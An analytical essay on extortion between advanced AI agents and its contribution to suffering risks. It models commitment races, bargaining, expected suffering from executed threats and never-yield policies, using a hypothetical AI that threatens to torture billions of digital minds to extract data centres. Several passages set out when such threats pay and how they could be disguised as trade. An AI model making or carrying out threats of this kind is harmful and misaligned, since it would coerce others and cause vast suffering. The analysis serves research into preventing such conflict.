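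Partial progress could make things worse, since Clifton warns that more credible commitments might embolden agents to threaten more often. Greater transparency also has mixed effects. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. But the rival has more reason to build one if it knows that someone is watching, because the threat works only if the other country knows about the device. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that agents who can simulate one another sometimes end up worse off because simulation makes new threats possible.

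### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) sets out a general model of how two AI agents, Alice and Bob, might settle a dispute over resources. The model has two phases, before and after a time T, which is when both agents first know which procedure, or "program", each has committed to using in the negotiation.

Before T, the agents can take three kinds of action. They can commit themselves to limits on their programs, such as never accepting less than half, or hand the remaining decisions to a successor. They can open or close channels through which they would learn about each other's commitments. They can also prepare by thinking more or developing better ways to commit.

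After T, the programs exchange demands and report what each agent will do if there is no agreement. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50 percent and Bob one for 70 percent, they can't both get what they want, so each carries out its fallback plan. The plan might be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. In the caretaker's dispute with the builder, it is to start the program that runs the minds.

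Narrowly missing an agreement need not be as bad as missing it by a lot. A reader's comment under *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two agents who each demand 51 percent but have limited their punishments in advance. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. If they start with 50 percent each, they both end up with 47, which is worse than a deal but far better than a war.

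The programs can also be conditional. Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept this, and otherwise insist on at least half. DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why the agents might still make incompatible demands, even with such flexible commitments. Suppose Alice registers her program on a server that both agents trust. Bob could read it before choosing his own and make his demand compatible with hers. But if he reads it first, he is probably planning to adapt to it, so Alice has a reason to add a clause that demands more from anyone who has read it.

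As an invented example, suppose Bob expects to get 30 percent if he looks. If he demands half without looking, he gets it if Alice's program agrees and gets nothing if it doesn't. On average he does better without looking if he thinks the chance of agreement is above 60 percent, so he might accept almost a 40 percent risk of conflict. If conflict would be worse for him than getting nothing, he will accept less risk, but perhaps still some. The same difficulty arises if Bob writes a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, because Alice can write one that demands more from such programs.

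DiGiovanni considers whether the agents could avoid this by reasoning alike, with each counting on the other to choose the same fair demand. But even agents that share a decision theory may understand the situation differently or have different evidence.

The model leaves out several things that matter in real disputes. All commitments are fully credible and neither agent has private information, so bluffing plays no part. DiGiovanni expects real agents to have private information and to make commitments that others may doubt, but doesn't think including these would greatly change which remedies look most promising. Only two agents interact at a time, so the model doesn't include the reputation either might gain by yielding or standing firm. It also leaves out the choices of human developers, who might train their systems to cooperate.

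The model doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni argues that even advanced AI systems may not learn enough about each other to do so, because their past dealings may have involved much lower stakes, and Bob's behaviour then depended on beliefs he may since have changed. Alice may also prefer not to find out what Bob will do, because knowing could leave her with a worse deal. If this is right, the small crash probabilities in Chicken are a poor guide to how often AI systems would carry out threats, though the model doesn't provide an alternative probability.

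DiGiovanni claims only that intelligence and the ability to make commitments don't guarantee peace, not that conflict is inevitable. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he wrote that he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, though he found several of the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

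## How much expected suffering might executed threats account for?

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much suffering to expect from executed threats, or of how likely it is that even one will be carried out. Researchers have mostly made comparisons instead. In 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk thought that threats might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. In its later introductory guide, it judges the worst s-risks to be much less likely than human extinction. These views are compatible because a rare event can contribute a lot to expected suffering if it is bad enough. 80,000 Hours makes a similar guess but says it doesn't know how likely s-risks are.

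Two short papers offer relevant mathematics, but neither calculates how much suffering threats would cause. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) models how vulnerable a target looks to a threatener, which can depend on how much the target cares about a goal, how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat and whether third parties would punish it. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) applies similar mathematics to all future suffering to examine how much of it comes from the worst futures. It calls it "very unlikely that large-scale threats will materialise in the future". *Research priorities for preventing threats* leaves open whether threats are the most likely cause of very bad futures or too improbable to be a main concern.

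In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that if executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of future resources, a mostly great future is unlikely on most of the moral views they consider. They assume this fraction rather than estimating it, and don't say how probable it is. They also give one reason so little work on threats is published: learning about threats can make people more likely to use them, so researchers are reluctant to circulate their work. Private estimates may therefore exist.

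The estimates on internet forums are offhand. One writer put an s-risk at about a tenth as likely as several powerful AI systems emerging together, and called this a wild guess. Kokotajlo has informally estimated the chance of an accident that reverses an AI's values at about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. Such an accident would cause suffering without any threat, however.

People have done more to quantify the risk of AI catastrophe in general. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made an argument that breaks this risk into parts, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns his argument into a computer model that expresses uncertainty as probability distributions. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculates a risk of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. The risk from threats can be broken up in the same way, but nobody has good figures for the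 parts.

### Multiplying the steps

An encounter, for this purpose, is a dispute in which one powerful agent could make a large threat against another. The suffering to expect from executed threats is then

E = N × t × r × x × S

where

- N is the number of encounters
- t is the chance that an encounter leads to a threat
- r is the chance that the target refuses, once there is a threat
- x is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat, once the target has refused
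- S is the average suffering caused by each executed threat.

Suppose t is 0.1, r is 0.2 and x is 0.5. A hundred encounters would then produce ten threats on average. Targets would refuse two of them, and threateners would carry out one of those two. If each executed threat, like the builder's, put two billion minds in agony, the expected number of minds in agony would be 20 million per encounter. These figures only illustrate the method. The formula leaves out threateners who inflict part of the harm before the target answers, or all of it after the target has complied.

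Each factor could easily be wrong by a lot. In the table below, the high value of each factor is ten times the low one.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encounters | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of a threat | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Chance of refusal | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Chance of execution after refusal | 0.1 | 1 |
| Minds in agony per execution | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| **Expected minds in agony** | **1.8 million** | **180 billion** |

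If each of the five factors could vary tenfold, the highest total would be 100,000 times the lowest. Some of them could vary by more than that. The number of encounters, for example, would be zero if a single AI took control of everything.

On the other hand, if the errors are independent, all five guesses are unlikely to be too high at once. Suppose each tenfold range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and each factor is roughly lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 90 percent range for the product then spans a factor of about 170 instead of 100,000.

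Even this narrower range makes it hard to summarise the risk in one number. The mean of the product is about 3.4 times its median, because a few very high values pull it up, and the true figure has a nearly 80% chance of being below the mean. For this reason, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. But expected suffering is a mean, so estimating it requires including the improbable high values that make it so unstable.

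### Factors that move together

The errors are probably not independent, and neither are the factors themselves. Suppose two kinds of future are equally likely. In the hostile kind, AI systems are spiteful and bad at bargaining, so t is 0.19, r is 0.35 and x is 0.9. In the peaceful kind, the figures are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The averages across the two futures are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, as in the worked case, and multiplying them gives one execution per hundred encounters. But the hostile future has about six executions per hundred encounters and the peaceful one almost none, so the correct average is about three. Multiplying the averages misses two-thirds of the executions because threats, refusals and follow-through are all more common in the same future.

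Other connections work in the opposite direction. If targets refuse twice as often, raising r from 0.2 to 0.4, the formula gives twice as many executions if nothing else changes. But threateners who expect a refusal have less reason to make a threat. If t falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the two changes cancel out, and if t falls further, refusing more often leads to fewer executions. The outcome depends on how strongly threateners respond, which is also the main disagreement in the dispute over never yielding. Giving in can also raise N, because a target known to give in may face more threats later.

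The size of a threat affects how often targets refuse it. If targets refuse one in five threats against two billion minds, and threateners carry out half of those, each threat puts 200 million minds in agony on average. A threat against ten billion minds causes less expected suffering only if targets refuse it less than one time in 25. A factor that looks reassuring by itself, such as a low refusal rate, may therefore be a result of how enormous the threats are.

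Credibility works in a similar way. Targets refuse nearly every threat when nobody believes threateners, but most of those threats are probably bluffs. As threats become more credible, threateners would carry out more of the refused ones, but targets refuse fewer. Suppose r is 0.8 when x is 0.1, 0.2 when x is 0.5, and 0.02 when x is 1. The share of threats executed, r times x, is then 8, 10 and 2 percent. With these numbers, executions are most common when threats are only half credible, so a technology that makes commitments somewhat easier to verify could increase executions before further improvements reduce them.

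A measure that prevents some threats may also make the remaining ones more harmful. A counterthreat, such as the baker's warning that she would have the man prosecuted, deters some threats but adds to the damage when a threatener carries out the threat anyway.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the act of making a threat can also burden the threatener, for instance by requiring preparation or harming its reputation. Heavy burdens of this kind discourage extortion, but they may lead those who still attempt it to make larger threats and demands. A policy that halves the number of threats by adding to these burdens therefore would not necessarily halve the suffering.

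### How a few extreme cases can dominate

The last factor, S, is an average, which can also mislead. Suppose that 99 of every 100 executed threats each put two billion minds in agony and the other puts two trillion in agony. The large one accounts for 91 percent of the suffering and raises the average to about 22 billion minds, although a typical executed threat harms only two billion. A random sample of 20 executed threats would have an 82 percent chance of including no large ones, and anyone relying on such a sample would underestimate the average by a factor of 11.

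*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* examines whether all future suffering is distributed in this lopsided way. It suggests modelling the amount of suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as how much powerful agents cooperate and what they value, which tends to give a lognormal distribution. How lopsided the distribution is depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of suffering. Moving up by one standard deviation on this log scale multiplies suffering by about 2.7 if σ is 1, by 7.4 if σ is 2 and by 20 if σ is 3.

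The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how concentrated expected suffering is. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 if nearly all of the expected suffering is in a tiny fraction of futures. For a lognormal distribution it equals erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function. The table gives this coefficient and the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst futures.

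| σ | Gini coefficient | Worst 1% of futures | Worst 5% | Worst 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 91% | 96% |

The essay offers several possible tests of whether extreme outcomes dominate, including a Gini coefficient of at least 0.75 and the worst 1 percent of futures containing more than half of the expected suffering. A lognormal distribution passes the first test when σ is above about 1.6 and the second when σ is above about 2.3. In this model, the disagreement over whether extreme outcomes dominate is about the size of σ, which nobody knows for future suffering.

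Other kinds of disaster give some guidance. War deaths have a long-tailed distribution, so concentrating on preventing the largest wars is at least plausible. The case for concentrating on the worst crimes is less clear, and police forces spend much, but far from all, of their effort on them. Industrial fishing and insect farming may rival factory farming, which might seem to be by far the largest present source of suffering. The essay concludes that future suffering is probably only moderately concentrated in the worst cases and recommends a balanced split of effort.

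The Center on Long-Term Risk puts more weight on the extremes. It argues in its guide that the suffering in the universe today is probably small compared with what it could become, since no civilisation seems to be settling space on a large scale or creating vast numbers of sentient minds. Future people may also eliminate many familiar causes of suffering, such as poverty and congenital disease, without our help. If both claims are right, we can gain much more by preventing the worst futures than by improving an average one.

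How unequal the distribution looks also depends on what is uncertain. If the universe might be either modest in size or unimaginably large, most of the suffering will be in the large version because it contains more of everything. That inequality is of little use in deciding what to do. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* therefore compares possible states of a settled civilisation by how much suffering we would expect from each, given what we know now. According to the essay, it is unclear whether the range exceeds six orders of magnitude when measured this way.

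### Threats compared with incidental suffering

Even if a few extreme futures contain most of the suffering, threats might not be the cause. An economy that runs on suffering digital workers could produce just as much. Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of Baumann's book on s-risks, points out that creating large numbers of artificial sentient beings could be very cheap and profitable. For example, experimenting on astronomical numbers of them might be the most reliable way to get accurate data.

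Incidental suffering can arise more simply than suffering from executed threats, because it requires no dispute, refusal or binding commitment. The activity that causes it also keeps benefiting whoever runs it, which gives them a reason to continue and expand that a threatener lacks once the target has refused. The record so far favours incidental causes too, since the suffering in factory farming and fishing is a by-product of producing food. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts most of the suffering caused by slavery as incidental, except for corporal punishment, which slaveholders used much as a threatener uses an executed threat.

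Threats could still cause more suffering per mind. A threatener chooses the harm because it is terrible for the target, whereas an employer of digital workers has no reason to make them suffer more than the work requires. Suppose the caretaker and the builder use half of their 200 data centres for digital workers, with a billion in each, and there is a 10 percent chance that the workers suffer. If a suffering worker counts for a hundredth of a mind in agony, the expected suffering is equivalent to 100 million minds in agony, as much as five encounters in the worked case contribute at 20 million each. If a suffering worker counts for only a thousandth, the total falls to 10 million, and a single encounter outweighs it. The comparison therefore depends partly on how one weighs mild suffering against extreme suffering, which is a moral question.

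The share of expected suffering that comes from threats also depends on how hard incidental suffering is to avoid. If engineers can easily design digital workers that don't suffer, most incidental suffering may disappear without further effort. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could also reduce it. Even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority that does care could pay the others to treat those minds better, as long as this costs little. But threateners exploit the same concern for digital minds. Trade could therefore reduce incidental suffering while leaving threats as a larger share of what remains.

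### Are such calculations too speculative to use?

A sceptic can reply that multiplying invented numbers only makes ignorance look precise. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* describes the quantification of these risks in general as speculative. Executed threats between powerful AI systems are especially hard to quantify because there is no record of past cases to help correct a bad guess.

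People can also choose numbers that justify almost anything. Suppose someone claims a one in a trillion chance of an executed threat against a trillion trillion minds. The expected number of victims is a trillion, which is 50,000 times the figure for an encounter in the worked case. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary stranger who asks Pascal for money and promises him an infinite repayment. However little Pascal believes the stranger, the expected gain from paying exceeds the cost.

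The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that ignoring extremely small probabilities doesn't require ignoring s-risks, because s-risks aren't that improbable. Astronomical suffering could arise in many separate ways, most of them through familiar mechanisms such as cruelty and indifference. New technology will add more ways, and a larger population would mean more potential victims. Ten independent pathways with a 1 percent chance each would give an almost 10 percent chance of at least one occurring. The essay concedes that nobody can calculate the precise probability.

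This is a better defence of studying s-risks in general than of concentrating on threats. Threats are only one of the ten pathways, and an executed threat requires several steps in succession, so it is less likely than any single step. The pathways also aren't fully independent, since many depend on advanced AI or on digital minds that can suffer. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* credits Magnus Vinding with the related point that someone can believe extreme futures contain most of the expected suffering and still refuse to prioritise any particular scenario, because the worst future may be one that nobody has imagined. That person would prefer measures that help in many scenarios.

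Even a correct estimate might not tell anyone what to do, because effects on the distant future may depend on so many unpredictable events that an action meant to prevent suffering could just as well increase it. The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that some events may fix conditions for a very long time, such as the arrival of an AI that can protect its goals from any later change. People would then need to predict the effects of their actions only up to that event. The guide admits that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting conditions would lead to more suffering.

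Mistaken priorities could also do harm. A chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* warns of "response risk", the danger that people who study existential risks will recommend measures that do more harm than good. For example, a developer who overestimated the risk from threats might equip its AI with powerful counterthreats, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that others may be unable to distinguish these from preparations for extortion. The anthology chapter recommends that researchers state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and use a wider range of methods.

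Breaking the risk into factors is one way to state the assumptions, and it can be useful even if nobody trusts the total. Halving the number of dangerous encounters halves the expected suffering whatever the values of the other factors, as long as those values don't change. Researchers can therefore compare ways of preventing threats by asking which factor each would change and how that would affect the others. They could also improve some of the estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* points to structured ways of questioning experts, developed by conservation biologists, and to forecasting techniques from intelligence work. But a donor choosing between work on threats and work on factory farming would still have to compare the totals, and for threats the total is little more than a guess.

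## Would a policy of never yielding lead to fewer executed threats?

A never-yield policy means always refusing concessions demanded under a threat. The argument for it is that the builder has nothing to gain by threatening the caretaker if it knows the caretaker will never give up a data centre under a threat. The argument against it is that some threateners will make threats anyway, because they don't know about the policy, don't believe it or don't care, and may carry them out when the target refuses. Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as an open question how far a commitment not to give in can counter extortion.

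### When a threat is worth making

Suppose a threatener commits in advance to carrying out its threat if the target refuses. It gains G if the target yields and loses k if it carries out the threat. If the target yields with probability p, the threatener gains pG − (1 − p)k on average, which is positive when p is greater than k/(G + k).

The builder demands ten data centres and would use two to carry out its threat, so G is 10, k is 2 and the threshold is 2/12, or one-sixth. If the caretaker yields to fewer than one threat in six, and the builder knows this, the builder makes no threats. If the caretaker yields more often than that, the builder makes a threat in every encounter and carries out the share that the caretaker refuses, 1 − p.

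The builder therefore carries out no threats at either extreme. A caretaker that never yields receives no threats, and one that always yields receives many, all of which succeed. The worst policy is to yield slightly more often than one time in six, because the builder then threatens every time and carries out about 83 percent of its threats. A target that mostly refuses but makes too many exceptions can do much worse than one that always gives in.

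The threshold falls when carrying out a threat takes fewer resources. If the builder could cause the same suffering with half a data centre, it would gain on average from making threats as long as the caretaker yielded more than about 5 percent of the time. A larger demand also lowers the threshold. With 38 data centres to gain and two to lose, the threshold is exactly 5 percent, although the caretaker would presumably refuse such a large demand more often.

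### Threateners who cannot be deterred

Now suppose that 5 percent of threateners make threats regardless of the target's policy. The table shows what happens on average in 100 encounters. The caretaker considers each executed threat as bad as losing 40 data centres, so the last column adds 40 for each executed threat to the number of data centres it gives up.

| Chance that the target yields | Threats | Executed threats | Data centres conceded | Total loss to the target |
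|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 185 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 200 | 3,400 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 900 | 1,300 |
| 97% | 100 | 3 | 970 | 1,090 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Never yielding leads to 0.05 executed threats per encounter, compared with 0.10 when the target yields 90 percent of the time and 0.03 when it yields 97 percent of the time. If a share u of threateners can't be deterred, yielding to most threats leads to fewer executed threats than never yielding only when the target yields to more than a share 1 − u of threats. That threshold is 95 percent when 5 percent of threateners can't be deterred, and 80 percent when 20 percent can't be.

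The effect of yielding also depends on why these threateners can't be deterred. One that committed itself before it knew whom it would face may still keep its word and spare the minds if it gets the data centres. A spiteful one may run the minds even after the caretaker yields. If all of the 5 percent would do that, they carry out five threats per 100 encounters under any policy. A target that yields 97 percent of the time then suffers almost three more from ordinary threateners, and one that always yields suffers the same five as one that never does.

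The threats that a never-yield policy fails to deter may also be unusually large. Suppose that undeterrable threateners stop if the target yields, but threaten 20 billion minds instead of two billion. In 100 encounters, never yielding would put 100 billion minds in agony, while yielding 97 percent of the time would put about 9 billion in agony. Never yielding would lead to less than twice as many executed threats, but more than 11 times as many minds in agony.

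### What concessions cost

The caretaker would still prefer never to yield. Its expected loss is then 200 data centres per 100 encounters, including the value it places on the suffering minds, compared with 1,000 if it always yields. Someone who wanted only to minimise executed threats would always yield, but the caretaker also cares about what it could do with the 1,000 data centres.

The caretaker has only 100 data centres, however, so after ten concessions it would have nothing left to give the next threatener. A builder that knows the caretaker always gives in would also have no reason to demand only ten, since the caretaker would rather lose 39 than see the threat carried out.

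Concessions can also attract more threateners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this is why many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in, and contrasts giving in with successful bargaining, which encourages others to trade. If the caretaker's reputation for yielding 97 percent of the time brought it two-thirds more encounters, it would suffer five executed threats for every three in the table, as many as if it never yielded.

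Carrying out a threat also affects the threatener's reputation. It makes future threats more credible and may frighten others, but it also makes them less willing to cooperate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* expects the overall effect to be bad for the threatener in most cases but is far from certain. If running the minds once would help the builder extort three data centres from other targets, the builder would more than recover the two it used, and the caretaker's refusal would not be enough to deter it.

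### Yudkowsky's case for refusing

The argument for refusal is that a target's policy affects which offers it receives. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) with two agents that can read each other's source code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both always cooperate, each gets 12 points in total; if both always defect, each gets 8.

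Suppose one agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided that the other cooperates in all four. The other would get 9 points and the agent making the offer would get 14. Nine points is better than the eight from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse. Otherwise, anyone who read its code would offer it only this bargain and never full cooperation, which is worth 12 points.

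He suggests a general rule that assumes some notion of a fair outcome. An agent should end up worse off than under the fair outcome only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, the agent should end up worse off than it would without any agreement only if its opponent does too.

Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail. If the caretaker hands over ten data centres, it is worse off and the builder is better off than if there had been no threat. If the caretaker refuses and the builder runs the minds, both are worse off, which the rule allows. An agent can therefore follow the rule and still end up in the outcome with the most suffering. The rule is meant to stop anyone profiting from a threat, and it prevents suffering only if that deters threateners.

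Agents with different ideas of fairness can still avoid ending up with nothing. Suppose one agent thinks 12 points each is fair, and a second thinks it should get 13 and leave the first 11. If the first agent accepted 11, it would reward others for claiming a self-serving idea of fairness. But it can safely accept a deal in which it gets 10 points and the second agent gets 11, because the second would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. Each agent can offer a series of such deals, each worse for its opponent than the last, until their offers match.

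A reader suggested giving each agent whatever its opponent considers fair for it. In this case the agents would get 11 and 12, and less would be wasted. Another reader objected that an agent could then reduce its opponent's share without losing anything itself, and that a slightly spiteful agent would do so. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops Yudkowsky's idea formally, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

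In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni explains why an agent might decline to exchange offers in this way. The essay imagines Friendly, an aligned AI, and Clippy, a misaligned one that is confident Friendly will back down and doesn't much mind a conflict. If Clippy takes part, Friendly will know that the worst conflict won't happen and may demand more than it otherwise would. Clippy therefore opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

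These intermediate deals also help less with extortion than with disputes over something that both sides have a claim to. The builder has no claim to the caretaker's data centres, so if it gets even one of them, it has gained from its threat.

### Will the threatener know, and will it care?

The calculations above assume that ordinary threateners know how often the target yields. Like a threatener, the target has to make its commitment credible, for example by ensuring that it would lose something by backing down. If the caretaker publicly promises its governments that it will never give in, it will lose their trust if it does. The United States has a public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists.

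A policy of never yielding leads to more executed threats if some threateners don't believe it. Suppose the caretaker never yields, but one in ten of the threateners it could deter believes that it yields a fifth of the time. These threateners also make threats, so the caretaker suffers about 14.5 executions per 100 encounters instead of five, more than if it yielded 90 percent of the time. Never yielding leads to fewer executions than yielding 90 percent of the time only if fewer than about one in 19 of the threateners it could deter are mistaken.

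*Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that a target could make itself harder to extort by splitting into many agents. If the caretaker divided its data centres among ten independent programs, the builder would have to extract a data centre from each to get the ten it wants. Each program might refuse in the hope that the others would give in, and giving in would be pointless if the builder was going to run the minds anyway because another program had refused. But separate agents might also be easier to extort one at a time.

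The threatener also has to learn about the policy before it commits to its threat. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents don't need to hurry, because they can keep thinking until they read one another's commitments. This doesn't help if the threatener never reads the target's commitment or can't tell targets apart.

In that case, the threatener has to go by how targets in general behave. Suppose some targets never yield and the rest always do. Threats are worthwhile as long as more than one-sixth of targets yield, so threateners make one in every encounter and carry it out whenever the target refuses. If 30 percent of targets adopt the never-yield policy, threateners carry out 30 threats per 100 encounters, and if 80 percent adopt it, they carry out 80. Ordinary threateners stop only when more than five-sixths of targets have adopted the policy,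 and executions then fall to five or fewer per 100 encounters. The policy could therefore do a lot of harm while it is spreading, even if everyone would be safer once it had spread.

Potential targets could avoid this by adopting the policy together and promising to help punish anyone who threatens one of them. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the average agent has an interest in such measures if it doesn't know whether it will make threats or receive them. But each agent would like the others to do the work, and an agent confident that it will only make threats has no reason to join.

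A threatener may also ignore the target's policy, for the same reason that the target ignores the threatener's commitment. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni reminds people who would refuse threats that "you aren't choosing your policy as a function of theirs".

By the builder's figures, a threat it will never withdraw is worth making if more than one in six targets yields to such threats. Suppose that a target known to yield faces a threat in every encounter. The caretaker then loses ten data centres each time it yields, and 40 each time it refuses a threatener that ignores its policy. Refusing is therefore better if fewer than one in four threateners ignore the policy. If the builder thinks half of all targets yield and the caretaker thinks a tenth of threateners ignore refusals, each has a good reason to stand firm, and the program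 starts.

Either side could win even if both can read each other's source code perfectly. The threatener might see that the target will refuse, and so give up, or the target might see that the threatener will follow through, and so give in. If only one side can read the other, the side that can't may have the advantage, because its own commitments are visible and it can't react to the other's. In principle, a human who sincerely resolved never to yield could have this advantage over an AI that could predict human behaviour perfectly.

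A target that can't yet commit itself credibly might close the channels through which it would learn about its rival's commitments. In the 2026 model of AI bargaining, DiGiovanni describes how this removes the rival's reason to make aggressive commitments in the hope of influencing the target. The target can reopen the channels once it has a way to commit to the policy it wants. This is risky, because the rival might close its channels too.

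Yudkowsky is more optimistic than DiGiovanni about agents that reason well. He has argued that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that appears committed, though he admits he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying problem. DiGiovanni also expects very aggressive demands to be unusual, since more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. They disagree mainly about whether the exceptions will be rare enough to ignore. For example, an AI with values very different from ours might find the risk of conflict worth taking.

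### What counts as a threat?

A target that refuses every threat has to know which demands are threats. That depends on the default, as it did with the baker's flour supplier. According to *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a demand is extortion only if the target's surrender is the best outcome for the threatener but worse for the target than the default. Carrying out the threat must also be worse than the default for both of them, and worse for the threatener than backing down.

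The builder's threat meets all these conditions if the default is for the builder to leave the caretaker alone. In many disputes, though, the two sides disagree about the default. When a company in a declining industry wants to cut wages, the union may see the default as existing pay, and management may see it as a profitable company. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviet Union assumed that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey.

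Doing nothing isn't always the default either. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* gives the example of someone who will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000, which seems like blackmail because people expect a rescue. It also mentions firefighters' strikes, in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people. If both had a policy of never yielding to threats, neither would make an offer, and both could believe they were following the policy correctly.

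This problem may seem less serious for the threats that worry s-risk researchers, since almost nobody would accept a default in which the builder tortures two billion minds. The caretaker could limit its policy to threats of that kind and bargain normally over everything else. But the builder could then disguise its threat. It could start running digital workers that suffer, say it needs them for production, and offer to shut them down in exchange for ten data centres.

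If the builder needs the workers, this is the sort of trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope will reduce suffering, and a caretaker that refuses to pay lets the suffering continue. If the builder created them only to be paid for stopping, it is extortion, and payment will encourage more of it. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a similar difficulty with a photographer who offers to sell an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. He may have photographed them by accident while photographing someone else, or he may spend his time where such couples meet.

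One way to avoid choosing a default is to ask whether the target would have been better off if everyone had known in advance that it would refuse. It would have been if the builder created the workers for the money, but not if the builder would have run them anyway. The answer can also be yes in ordinary bargaining, though. The baker's flour supplier might have kept his old price if he had known that she would never accept a higher one, but raising it isn't extortion.

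Even if both sides agree on what counts as a threat, a policy of refusal may fail if the target can't see clearly what the other side is doing. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models a player who claims resources and another who sees the claim imperfectly and decides whether to contest it. They sometimes end up in conflict even though they know each other's preferences, and the risk is greater when the claim is harder to see. When they play repeatedly, the second player can deter aggressive claims if the first knows what the second has seen, but deterrence may be impossible if that stays private. This suggests that a policy of refusal would work better with a shared record of who demanded what, so that both sides could tell when the target was enforcing the policy.

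### Yielding some of the time

In the table, a target that yields to 10 percent of threats suffers slightly fewer executions than one that never yields. Threats remain unprofitable as long as the target yields to less than one-sixth of them, and each concession to an undeterrable threatener that keeps its word prevents an execution. Yielding to just under one-sixth of threats reduces executions from five to about 4.2 per 100 encounters.

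Partial refusal is more useful when the other side has some claim to what it wants. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 10 dollars or get nothing, and one considers an even split fair. If the other insists on 6 dollars, the first can accept with probability just under 5/6. The other then gets slightly less than 5 dollars on average and would have done better to ask for half. If it insists on 9 dollars, the probability has to be just under 5/9. Yudkowsky has recommended this approach, and DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for rejecting demands in proportion to their unfairness.

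More generally, if the threatener could fairly expect to gain F without a threat, the target can safely yield with any probability below (F + k)/(G + k). In extortion, F is zero, which gives the threshold from the start of this section. The target can then yield often only if carrying out the threat takes a lot of resources. If the builder needed a tenth of a data centre to run its minds, the caretaker could safely yield to less than 1 percent of threats. Partial refusal therefore prevents the fewest executions when causing suffering takes the fewest resources.

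The target also has to estimate what the threatener stands to gain and lose, and a mistake can lead to many executed threats. If the caretaker thought the builder would have to use four data centres instead of two, it would put the threshold at about 29 percent and might yield 28 percent of the time. But the true threshold is about 17 percent, so the builder would threaten it in every encounter and carry out 72 of every 100 threats. If the caretaker knows little about what the builder stands to lose, it is safer never to yield, or to yield at a rate well below its best estimate of the threshold.

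The caretaker also has to decide once for the whole dispute, rather than draw a new random number each time the builder repeats a demand. If it has a 16 percent chance of yielding each time, and the builder can ask three times before carrying out its threat, the chance that it eventually yields is about 41 percent. Sticking to one decision could be difficult if the builder returns with a lower demand and the caretaker can't tell whether the builder has changed its mind for an honest reason.

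Others have looked for bargaining rules that give agents less reason to make threats. An equal split of the savings from avoiding a threat would not do this. If the builder carried out its threat, it and the caretaker would lose 42 data centres in total. Under an equal split, each should end up 21 better off than in that case, so the caretaker would hand over 19. If the builder committed five data centres to the threat instead of two, the same rule would have the caretaker hand over 47.5. The builder would therefore gain by making its threat as harmful as possible.

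The ROSE value, a rule from 2022, weakens this incentive. It is calculated by supposing that each agent in turn takes the lead and offers the others just enough to go along with its plan, and then averaging the results. If every agent has a button that destroys part of another's winnings regardless of what anyone does, the outcome stays the same. However, extortion depends on conditional threats, which can still benefit the threatener under the ROSE value. The benefit depends on what the threatener can get for itself, not on how much the threat hurts, so the builder would have much less reason to add more minds.

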